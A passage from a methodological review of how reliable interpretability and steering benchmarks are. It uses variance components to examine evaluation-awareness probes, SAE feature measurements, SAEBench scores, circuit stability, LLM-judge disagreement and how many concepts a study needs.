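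Even 184 is optimistic, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Noël found that treating the 36 pairs as independent more than doubled the estimated coefficient for the full design.

Noël also gives a much lower figure of about nine pairs, but this is hard to justify for these four models because it assumes that they differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, whereas the models' averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The published scores come from a single choice of prompts, so their spread includes the interaction that more pairs would average out.

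### The trend with model size

Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models represent evaluation more clearly. Chaudhary and colleagues found that scores rose with size, and Manek found that they fell. Noël could produce either result by changing only the prompts. The three rows below use the same evaluation prompt, which describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring, with different deployment prompts:

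| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation runs from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Both published correlations lie inside that range.

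A correlation over four models could be mostly noise, and the change of sign alone doesn't rule this out, because pure noise would still produce both signs on all six evaluation prompts 83% of the time. Better evidence comes from splitting the scoring texts in half and calculating each pair's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to 0.87 for the full set of texts. So the trend depends on the prompt pair and is fairly stable for any given pair.

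The directions also differed between prompt pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. Two directions from the same prompt pair but different items were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9995. Braun's steering vectors also changed direction with the type of training prompt, but vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets.

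The two findings are compatible if scores vary more between concepts than between models. In the table above, changing the deployment prompt shifts a model's score by 0.02 to 0.09. That is large compared with the 0.023 spread between models, but it might be small compared with the difference between an easy concept and a hard one.

### Implementation choices and meaningless directions

Published descriptions of the method don't state which layers count toward the maximum, whether to drop whitespace tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, or how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit one published description and added them to the design as a facet. Implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. The coefficient was 0.526 for a claim about one fixed implementation and 0.041 for a claim about all of them. During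 the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result.

Most researchers want their conclusion to hold for any reasonable implementation. Publishing the code lets others reproduce the score, but it doesn't make the score generalize to other implementations.

The scores also may not measure awareness of evaluation at all. The "testing" texts are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" texts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separates them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. As a control, Noël scrambled the labels in a training set from one of the earlier studies, which removes any information about evaluation from the resulting directions. These directions still scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones.

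In an analysis of seven models, adjusting the scores for this baseline raised their reliability (Eρ²) from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the baseline on average, so the more reliable scores partly measure how far a model falls below the score of a meaningless direction.

### Other model families and the limits of the study

Noël repeated the design on two more families:

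| Family | Models | Model's share of variance | Eρ², one prompt pair | Model-by-prompt ÷ model-by-item | Correlations with size | Share positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% |

The 0.012 for Qwen2.5 differs from the 0.018 above because Noël calculated it another way, apparently with one block of items instead of four.

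In all three families, the model-by-prompt interaction is larger than both the model component and the model-by-item interaction, and the choice of prompts can reverse the trend with model size. The amounts differ greatly between families, but this may be chance, because with four models the model component has only three degrees of freedom. Applying the standard interval for a variance to the Qwen2.5 models' averages gives a range for Eρ² of 0 to just under 0.5, which includes the result for OLMo-2. Even the top of that range is too low to support a ranking from one prompt pair.

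The choice of models matters as much as their number. The coefficient for comparing model families with a single prompt pair was 0.00002 with three families and 0.640 after Noël added a fourth, SmolLM2. All the SmolLM2 models have under 2 billion parameters, so the apparent differences between families are partly differences in size. Noël treats the 0.640 as a warning rather than a measure of reliability.

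The size of the prompt component also depends on the 12 prompts. Noël designed them to cover a range of situations, and other researchers' prompts might vary less or more. The six evaluation prompts include descriptions of an oversight trial, a red-team test, a certification and a leaderboard. Being watched by supervisors and being ranked on a leaderboard are arguably different concepts. If so, part of the prompt component is variation between closely related concepts, and a study with a narrower definition of "being evaluated" would find a smaller prompt component. Even then, the component wouldn't measure how much results vary between concepts as different as refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge. Noël used refusal as a second concept only in the comparison with meaningless directions.

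### The token at which researchers measure a feature

In a second G-study, SAE features are the object of measurement. To find out how much a feature matters, researchers often switch it off at one token, usually the one where it is most active, and measure how much the model's next-token prediction changes. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the choice of token then depends on the SAE, so two SAEs may be compared at different places in the text.

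For each of two small Gemma models, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights and changed one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Because the starting weights were the same, a given feature should represent roughly the same thing in all six. But two SAEs gave the same token for only 14% of features on one model and 11% on the other.

Most of the apparent difference between SAEs in which features matter came from measuring the features on different tokens. When each SAE used its own tokens, the feature-by-SAE interaction accounted for 7.6% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, the interaction for the same features fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the size of the drop on Gemma-3-1B depends partly on the rule.

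In an earlier analysis with six tokens per feature, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens for the same feature and SAE, so a measurement at only one token has a lot of error. More generally, an interaction can come from a test condition that is determined by the object being tested. AxBench creates a similar risk by searching for each method's steering strength separately.

### Rerunning SAEBench on the same SAE

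Developers often compare new SAE designs on SAEBench, a suite of tests of SAE quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) first measured how much the scores vary for a single SAE by running each test on it five times with different random seeds.

In the sparse probing tests, a classifier has to recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from only a few SAE features. One version uses five datasets and the other 113. Automated interpretation tests whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it is active. The last two tests in the table measure whether switching features off removes one concept without affecting others.

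| Test | Average score | Standard deviation over five seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
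| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs with one run each. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation, which allows for estimating the noise from only five runs. The seed has little effect on most of the tests. The two tests that switch features off are much noisier relative to their scores, and on some versions of both, an SAE scores lower as it trains for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test.

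### Retraining four similar SAEs

Chanin's second experiment is closer to how developers use SAEBench. It compares four variants of one SAE design that differ in a single setting. Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds, scored nine snapshots from each training run, and divided each metric's variance among variants, seeds and snapshots.

Only seven of the 34 metrics had a between-variant share above 20%, a level that noise alone would exceed less than once in a thousand trials. Four of these are what Chanin calls core reconstruction metrics, which mostly measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations. The other three are the 113-dataset probing test with one feature, the same test with five features, and a score for whether editing one fact about something, such as a city's country, leaves its other facts unchanged. Fifteen metrics had a share below 10%, which is consistent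 with no detectable difference between the variants.

These shares are slightly different from the variance components of a G-study. The variance between the variants' averages still contains some noise from training, because each average comes from only three runs. Subtracting a third of the seed variance corrects for this:

| Probing test | Variants | Seeds | Variants after correction | Average rank correlation between seeds |
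| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 datasets, one feature | 27% | 8% | 24% | 0.67 |
| 113 datasets, five features | 25% | 9% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Five datasets, one feature | 5% | 71% | −19% | −0.33 |
| Five datasets, five features | 9% | 64% | −12% | 0.07 |

For the larger test, this implies an Eρ² of 0.7 to 0.75 when the variants are ranked using one training run each, with scores averaged over that run's snapshots. For the smaller test, the component is negative, so the scores provide no evidence that the variants differ. The rank correlations in the last column are consistent with both results. All of these figures are rough because there are only four variants and three seeds.

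The larger test also did worse at other settings. With two features, the variants' share was 15% and the seeds' share was 34%, and the correction reduces the variants' share to about 4%. A developer who had chosen that setting would have had little basis for ranking the variants.

When the SAEs are this similar, the metrics also rank them differently. Chanin excluded the noisiest metrics and compared the rankings from each remaining pair. The average rank correlation was 0.08 for these four variants and 0.44 for four SAEs with much larger differences. The choice of metric is therefore another facet, and it matters most for the small improvements that developers usually test.

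### The 113 datasets and the five

It is tempting to credit the larger probing test's reliability to its 113 datasets, but the two tests also differ in regularization. The larger one penalises large weights in the classifier and tunes the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. Chanin describes this tuning as another reason the scores are more stable. (The main text says that the smaller test has five datasets, though one appendix refers to eight.)

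If the datasets' noise were independent and equally large in both tests, going from five datasets to 113 would reduce the noise in the average by a factor of √(113/5), or 4.8. The standard deviations above fell by a factor of about nine with one feature and 1.5 with five features. Five runs are too few to measure these ratios well, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require running the tuned classifier on the five datasets, or the untuned one on the 113.

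Neither experiment can show how much error comes from the choice of concepts, because every run uses the same datasets. A new seed changes details such as how the classifier trains, but it never replaces language identification with, say, sarcasm detection. A difference of 0.008 is reliable for those 113 datasets but might not hold for another 113.

Suppose the difference in score between two SAEs varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.05. The choice of datasets then adds a standard error of 0.05/√113 = 0.005 to the average difference in the larger test, which has 113 datasets, and 0.05/√5 = 0.022 in the smaller test, which has five. With five features, reseeding noise is only about 0.003 in the larger test and 0.004 in the smaller. In this example, an error estimate based only on reseeding would leave out most of the error in both tests, and nearly all of it in the smaller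 one.

Chanin doesn't resample the real datasets in the appendices. The closest experiment there uses artificial activations with known features and draws new probing tasks for each of three seeds. Chanin averages the results over the seeds and doesn't report how much the new tasks changed the SAEs' ranking.

### A positive result from one dataset

The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs help with probing in practice. Each dataset is a yes-or-no task, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The team had originally collected datasets for other purposes and discarded some. Several of the remaining datasets share a source, so there are fewer than 113 independent concepts.

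For each dataset, the team chose whichever of five ordinary probing methods scored best on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE-based probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, it chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Including SAE probes also did not improve the average score when training data were scarce or unbalanced.

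Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this dataset may be one of the few on which SAEs do better. Their own SAE probes beat ordinary probes on just 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of a text. When the SAE probes combined information from all the tokens, as Bricken's did, they won on 19.6%. This comparison was partly unfair because the ordinary probes still used one token. When they could also use all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

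The comparisons that used all the tokens covered at most 60 datasets, so the percentages are rough, but someone who picked one dataset at random and used the weaker baseline would have had about a one in five chance of finding that SAEs were better. Because of the method-by-concept interaction, the result of a test on one dataset depends on which dataset was picked. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check whether this explains the original result, because they didn't have access to Bricken's dataset.

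### Circuits found from resampled data

Some interpretability methods, such as circuit discovery, produce a diagram instead of a score. Circuit discovery looks for the small set of connections inside a model that carries out a particular task. It estimates each connection's importance on many example inputs, averages the estimates and keeps the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the inputs.

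The study used three standard tasks: working out which person in a sentence receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each combination of task and model, the study ran the whole procedure on 100 bootstrap resamples of the inputs. It measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

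The average overlap was 0.561. It was 0.790 when the team generated new datasets of the same kind, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They didn't paraphrase the verb task's prompts, so that last average covers fewer cases. For the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order.

This result is doubtful evidence that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to moderate changes in the prompts, which is how Méloux and colleagues interpret it. Resampling a dataset is meant to imitate drawing a new one of the same size, so the first two tests should give similar results. The circuits also differed in quality between the tests. On the task about who receives something, circuits for the base Llama model failed to reproduce the model's answer on 66% of inputs after resampling, but on only 15% with new datasets.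 The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets.

Analysis choices mattered too. On the year task with the instruction-tuned Llama, seven reasonable configurations of the method produced circuits of 10 to 33 connections. One of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

The team suggests an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight reported combinations of model and task meets it:

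| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives something | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Of the three tasks, verb agreement gave the most stable circuits on every model. Resampling the inputs measures only the error within each task, because the tasks themselves stay fixed. A fourth task could be as stable as verb agreement or as unstable as the other two, and three tasks are too few to estimate which is more likely.

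## Checking whether the judge changes the ranking

Most steering benchmarks use only one judge. Another judge would give different scores, and it might also rank the methods differently, depending on how the two judges disagree.

### Strictness, favouritism and disagreement about concepts

Suppose one judge has scored methods A and B on four concepts, and three others then score the same text. The strict judge takes 0.3 off every score. The partial judge adds 0.3 to every score for B. The erratic judge has no overall preference, but it raises A's lead by 0.6 on some concepts and lowers it by 0.6 on others. This table gives A's lead over B, in invented numbers:

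| Concept | Original judge | Strict judge | Partial judge | Erratic judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

A judge that is equally strict with both methods lowers both averages but doesn't change A's lead. A judge that is harsh about one concept doesn't change the ranking either, as long as it is equally harsh on text from both methods.

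The biased judge puts B ahead by 0.1. With 4,000 similar concepts, B would still be ahead by about 0.1, because the judge adds the extra 0.3 to B's score in every comparison. Only scores from other judges can reveal this bias or reduce its effect.

The erratic judge matches the original on average only because its deviations happen to cancel over these four concepts. On concepts 1 and 4 alone, B leads by 0.3 with the erratic judge, but A leads by 0.3 with the original. Deviations of this size add a standard error of 0.6/√n to the lead over n concepts, which is 0.3 for four concepts and 0.06 for 100.

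In a G-study, strictness is the judge component σ²(j), favouritism is the method-by-judge component σ²(mj), and disagreement about particular concepts and methods is part of σ²(mcj,e). A benchmark with one judge can't estimate any of them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about a standard reliability coefficient, which can have the same value when calculated from one judge's verdicts as it would for a scorer that makes no errors.

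A strict judge can also narrow the gaps between methods on AxBench's scale, because scores near zero can't fall much further, but it usually won't change the methods' order.

### How far judges agree about steered text

Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 score steered text. They measured agreement among the three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.81 over all seven methods together, but lower for most of the methods individually, including four of the five below. PCA steers along the direction in which the activations vary most. DPO and MetaSteer both train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

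| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All seven methods together | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Pooling probably raises alpha because some methods are obviously better than others, and all three judges score those methods higher. The pooled alpha is therefore weak evidence about whether the judges agree on close comparisons.

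The version of the intraclass correlation in the last column ignores a constant difference in strictness between judges, whereas alpha counts it as disagreement. The two are nearly equal for LoRA, difference-in-means and PCA, but far apart for prompting and DPO. That suggests the judges differ in how generously they score prompting and DPO in particular, which is favouritism. Jafari and colleagues also noticed that one judge was more lenient, for example on those two methods. They regard the differences as largely a matter of scale and report that the ranking of methods was stable across judges. But they don't report the method-by-judge component, so we can't tell how close two methods' scores would have to be for a change of judge to reverse their order.

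Judges can disagree a lot about single responses and still agree about methods. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-4o each gave 7,200 verdicts on whether the steered or the unsteered text was better. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.38), but most of the disagreement averaged out, and the paper's main method scored +15.25% with one judge and +15.42% with the other. The study also tested whether a correction improved on plain steering for four ways of finding a direction. Both judges found an improvement for three of them, but only DeepSeek found one for probe directions.

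Some of the apparent disagreement between judges is noise in each judge's own scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same responses 50 times. The intraclass correlation between repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, the judge AxBench uses, and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Even if the two judges' scores correlated perfectly once this noise was averaged out, their single scores would correlate at only about √(0.58 × 0.77), or 0.67. A low correlation between judges' single scores is therefore weak evidence that they apply different criteria.

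Robertson and colleagues rescored 88,000 stored responses from Gemma-3-27B with two more judges. The responses covered 20 concepts, each tested with a prompting baseline and 39 combinations of layer and strength. The three judges differed in strictness, with average concept scores of 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1 out of 100, but they mostly agreed about which combinations brought out the concept more strongly, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.96.

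The judges agreed less about which concepts are easiest to steer. When each judge picked its own best combination for every concept, the rank correlations between their rankings of the concepts were 0.93, 0.72 and 0.68. With only 20 concepts, the lowest correlation has an approximate 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.86. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge wouldn't change which concepts they'd call most or least steerable. That seems fair for the extremes, but not for concepts near the middle.

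All three judges chose the same best combination for nine of the 20 concepts. Two of the three agreed on another seven, and all three chose differently for the remaining four. The scores at the chosen settings were similar, so the disagreement made little difference here. It still matters for a benchmark like AxBench, where the judge picks the steering strength.

These comparisons cover the judges' rankings of concepts and settings, not of methods. The stored responses include some produced by prompting, so they could also show whether the judges agree that prompting beats steering, but Robertson and colleagues left prompting out when they compared the judges' rankings.

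### Ratings by people

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with human raters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Their steering method, CCS, starts from a vector like the difference-in-means vector and removes directions that other concepts share. Twenty-three people rated 296 responses from four steering methods and the unsteered model, on ten AxBench concepts. The raters didn't know which method had produced a response, and they used nearly the same scoring rules as the judge.

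| Rating | Rank correlation between people and judge | Exact agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | 0.548 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 71.1% |

The correlation for fluency is low partly because people gave 77% of the responses the top rating, which left little variation for the judge to match. The judge gave 175 of the 296 responses a 1 for fluency, so people's ratings were 0.33 higher on average. For concepts, people often disagreed with one another too, which limits how well any judge could match them.

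Human raters and the judge ranked all five methods in the same order. Both gave CCS an overall score of 1.01, but one gave the second-place method, Linear-AcT, 0.50 and the other gave it 0.66. CCS's lead was therefore either 0.51 or 0.35. The 0.16 difference is too small to change this ranking, but a difference of that size could reverse a closer one. It may be partly due to chance, because each method had only about 60 responses and a single person rated most of them.

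The study also left out concepts about code and mathematics, which make up about 30% of AxBench's list, and concepts such as punctuation marks, where successful steering looks like broken text. Judges may be least reliable on these concepts, but the study did not test this.

Earlier human checks were smaller. Yang and colleagues describe AxBench's own check, in which five people each scored 30 responses from six methods. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and people and 0.57 among the people. This supports the judge's ratings in general, but each person scored only about five responses per method, too few to show whether the judge favours a particular method. Jafari and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a single annotator on 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70. Their comparison has the same limitation.

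### Why shares from other benchmarks don't carry over

Studies of language models more broadly report much larger judge effects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges decide whether 141 responses to hazardous prompts were safe. Each judge used five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats. Differences between judges that varied from response to response (the item-by-judge interaction) accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while the wording accounted for less than 5%.

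An item in this study is a prompt together with one system's response. The steering equivalent is one method's response for one concept, so an item-by-judge interaction would combine three things with very different consequences for a ranking. Suppose that interaction had a variance of 0.44 in a steering study with 500 concepts and one judge:

- If it all came from judges being harsh about particular concepts, whatever the method, it would add nothing to the error in the ranking.
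- If it all came from particular pairings of method and concept, it would add 0.44 ÷ 500, or 0.0009.
- If it all came from favouritism towards methods, it would add the full 0.44.

The interaction's share also depends on the responses and the judges. About 94% of Messing's items were safe, so the result depended mainly on the few that weren't. Switching to a logistic model, which suits such lopsided data better, raised the interaction's share from 44% to 87%. In a separate analysis, the share was 60.6% with three closed frontier models as judges and 28.3% with three open-weight ones.

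In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and used the same five models as judges. With one judge and one answer per question, the judge's overall offset (its general tendency to score high or low) accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score.

This 94% describes how far one model's average would move if someone swapped the judge or sampled new questions and answers, not the error in comparing two models. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the offsets separately for each model, so each offset combines a judge's general strictness with its favouritism towards that model. The two can be separated by treating their published averages for every pairing of model and judge as a five-by-five G-study, which gives components of about 0.44 for models, 0.34 for judges and 0.33 for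 the model-by-judge interaction. So roughly half of the offset is strictness, which cancels when one judge scores every model.

The other half is still a serious problem because it limits Eρ² to about 0.57 with one judge, compared with 0.87 with all five. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did about half the time, whether it scored five answers per question or 50. On a second benchmark, which used mental health conversations, this happened about 20% of the time.

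Part of the interaction comes from a judge that barely distinguishes between the models. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five averages between 7.87 and 8.02, while GPT-5.2 gave averages from 6.09 to 8.67. Qwen also rated itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. A judge's preference for its own writing should matter less in a steering benchmark, because every method's text comes from the same underlying model, but it could still affect scores through the training data. In AxBench, gpt-4o-mini wrote the examples of each concept and then judged the results, so a finetuned model may score well partly because it has learned to write like the judge. Jafari and colleagues raise this concern, and a judge from another developer would help test it.

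Researchers can't reuse a correction for a judge's leniency from another benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on the mental health benchmark.

### Rescoring a subset

The method-by-judge component has to come from rescoring the steering benchmark's own stored responses. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did similar rescoring, using four more judges on 1,000 stored responses. The original judge and all four new ones ranked the same model first for how often it recovered from steering partway through an answer.

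For a comparison of steering methods, the steps are:

1. Draw a random subset of concepts and keep every method's scored responses for each. Messing suggests at least 30 items for a pilot study, but 100 concepts would detect much smaller effects.
2. Rescore these responses with one or two judges from other developers, using the same scoring rules. On a smaller subset, let each judge also repeat the search for the best steering strength.
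3. For each pair of methods, calculate the lead on every concept under each judge, and subtract one judge's lead from the other's. The average of these differences estimates how much more one judge favours the first method. Calculate its standard error across concepts.
4. Fit the full model to estimate σ²(mj), σ²(mc) and σ²(mcj,e), and compare the designs that the budget allows.

With five methods and three judges, the method-by-judge component has eight degrees of freedom, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 3.7 times the estimate, even before allowing for other noise. That is precise enough to do little more than distinguish a negligible component from a dominant one.

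As an example of the last step, suppose that σ²(mj) is 0.004, σ²(mc) is 0.10 and σ²(mcj,e) is 0.20. The error variances for some possible designs are:

| Design | Scores per method | Error from favouritism | Error from concepts and noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 concepts, one judge | 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0070 |
| 200 concepts, one judge | 200 | 0.0040 | 0.0015 | 0.0055 |
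| 100 concepts, two judges score everything | 200 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 100 concepts, each judge scores half | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 |
| 200 concepts, each judge scores half | 200 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 |

Here a second judge helps more than another 100 concepts, and it doesn't require any new text. With only 20 concepts to start from, doubling the concepts would help slightly more, reducing the total from 0.019 to 0.0115, compared with 0.012 for adding a judge. If σ²(mj) is close to zero, a second judge only averages out scoring noise, and the money is usually better spent on concepts.

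The designs that split the concepts between judges adapt Zhu and colleagues' proposal to assign judges to questions in rotation. Rotation requires no more judgments than using one judge throughout. In a steering benchmark, the same judge has to score every method on a given concept and choose the steering strengths for it. Otherwise, differences in the judges' strictness don't cancel when the methods are compared.

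### Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right

The method-by-judge component measures only how judges differ. If they all overrate the same method equally, the component is zero, but the ranking can still be wrong. Messing and Zhu et al. both acknowledge that averaging more judges doesn't remove an error they share.

Judges often make the same errors on tasks with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5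 independent judges. Varying the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

Steering judges may also make the same mistakes because they usually follow the same scoring rules. For Jafari and colleagues' question about clothes drawers, GPT-4o-mini rated the prompted response 1 on all three scales and the DPO response 2 on all three, a lead of 1.0 for DPO. The human annotator differed on two ratings, giving the prompted response a 2 for fluency and the DPO response a 1 for relevance to the instruction. By AxBench's formula, the human ratings give overall scores of 1.2 and 1.5, a lead of 0.3. One pair can't show that GPT-4o-mini favours DPO, but a second language model that scored the same way would have appeared to confirm the larger lead.

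People can serve as another judge in the rescoring procedure. With a small budget, it is best to have them rate the two leading methods on many concepts rather than every method on a few. If the difference between one method's lead over the other in human scores and its lead in automatic scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 across concepts, rating 100 concepts would estimate the average difference to within about 0.12.

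## Working out how many concepts are needed

The number of concepts a study needs can vary widely depending on whether it aims to estimate one method's average, find the better of two methods, or rank many methods. Judging by AxBench's results, six concepts could be enough to show that prompting beats SAEs, but separating difference-in-means from SAEs at one layer could take more than 4,000.

### Estimating one method's average

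The FLAS scores have a variance of about 0.040 between concepts and 0.182 within a concept, from prompts and noise together. If a study gives each of n(c) concepts its own n(p) prompts, with one response per prompt, the squared standard error of the average is

0.040/n(c) + 0.182/[n(c) × n(p)]

There are many ways to divide 1,000 responses:

| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Error variance from concepts | Error variance from within concepts | Standard error |
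| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 0.00200 | 0.00018 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00040 | 0.00018 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00018 | 0.015 |

Adding concepts reduces error more than adding prompts per concept, even though most of the variance in a single score comes from differences within a concept. Every response has a new prompt and new noise, so all three designs average those differences over 1,000 responses. They average the differences between concepts over 20, 100 or 1,000 concepts, depending on the design. With 20 concepts, the differences between concepts account for 92% of the error variance.

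For a 95% margin of ±0.05, a study needs 90 concepts with ten prompts each (900 responses) or 342 concepts with one prompt each (342 responses). However, one response per concept is too little to show which concepts are hard. With 1,000 responses, testing 500 concepts with two prompts each, instead of 1,000 concepts with one, allows separate estimates of the variance between concepts and within them, and raises the standard error only from 0.015 to 0.016.

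This depends on each concept having its own prompts. If 1,000 concepts shared one prompt, a hard prompt would lower all the scores, and adding concepts would not average this out. If prompts caused all the variance within a concept, the standard error could be as large as √0.182, or 0.43. Using the rough estimate of 0.05 to 0.07 for the variance from prompts, it could be 0.22 to 0.26. The problem is smaller when comparing two methods, because a hard prompt usually lowers both methods' scores.

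Messing reached a similar conclusion about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, where differences between items made up 80% of the variance. The best plan was to use each call on a new item until the items ran out, and then on new wordings of the prompt. Repeating every call three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes an exception, in which the variance of the noise falls with the square of the number of repeats. Spreading calls over too many items then increases the error, so the best design has an intermediate number of items. This kind of noise arises when a statistic multiplies noisy averages together, but not in a plain average of response scores.

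### When a new concept is expensive

The calculation above treats a new concept as free, which is nearly true for FLAS because it only has to read the concept's description. Other methods have a setup cost for each concept. Let C be that cost, measured in scored responses. The best number of prompts per concept is then

√(C × 0.182/0.040) = √(4.55 × C)

| Cost of a new concept, in scored responses | Best number of prompts per concept |
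| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 70 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 67 |

For difference-in-means on AxBench, most of the setup work is the search for a steering strength, which takes 70 responses (14 strengths on five instructions). Wu and colleagues estimate that training examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under half a cent for a concept's 72 positive examples. If the other methods' variances resemble FLAS's, the best design would score each concept on about 18 instructions.

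AxBench scores only five responses per concept, but it generates test responses at all 14 strengths, so each scored response requires generating 14. Setting up a new concept therefore takes only as many generated responses as five scored ones do, which makes the best number of prompts per concept about five. Generating 18 test responses per concept, only at the chosen strength, would give the same precision with about 40% as many generated responses. But an analyst could then no longer repeat the strength search on the other half of the instructions.

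Trained methods need more computation. Jin and colleagues cite about 666 trillion operations per concept for ReFT-r1, a method from the AxBench paper that trains one direction for both detection and steering. Gemma-2-2B needs roughly the same amount to write 1,000 responses of 128 tokens. If we ignore the judge's fees, the best design would use dozens of prompts per concept.

AxBench tested full finetuning on only 20 concepts because of limited resources. With 20 concepts and FLAS's variances, five scored responses per concept give a standard error of 0.062. Scoring fifty per concept would reduce it to 0.047 without training another model, but adding more responses could never reduce it below 0.045.

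### Whether 100 concepts were enough for FLAS

Jin and colleagues set aside 500 concepts, evaluated most versions of FLAS on 100 of them, and argue that 100 give a stable average score. To check, they scored the main version on all 500 and drew 10,000 random samples of 100 concepts. In 95% of the samples, the average was within 0.038 of the average for all 500.

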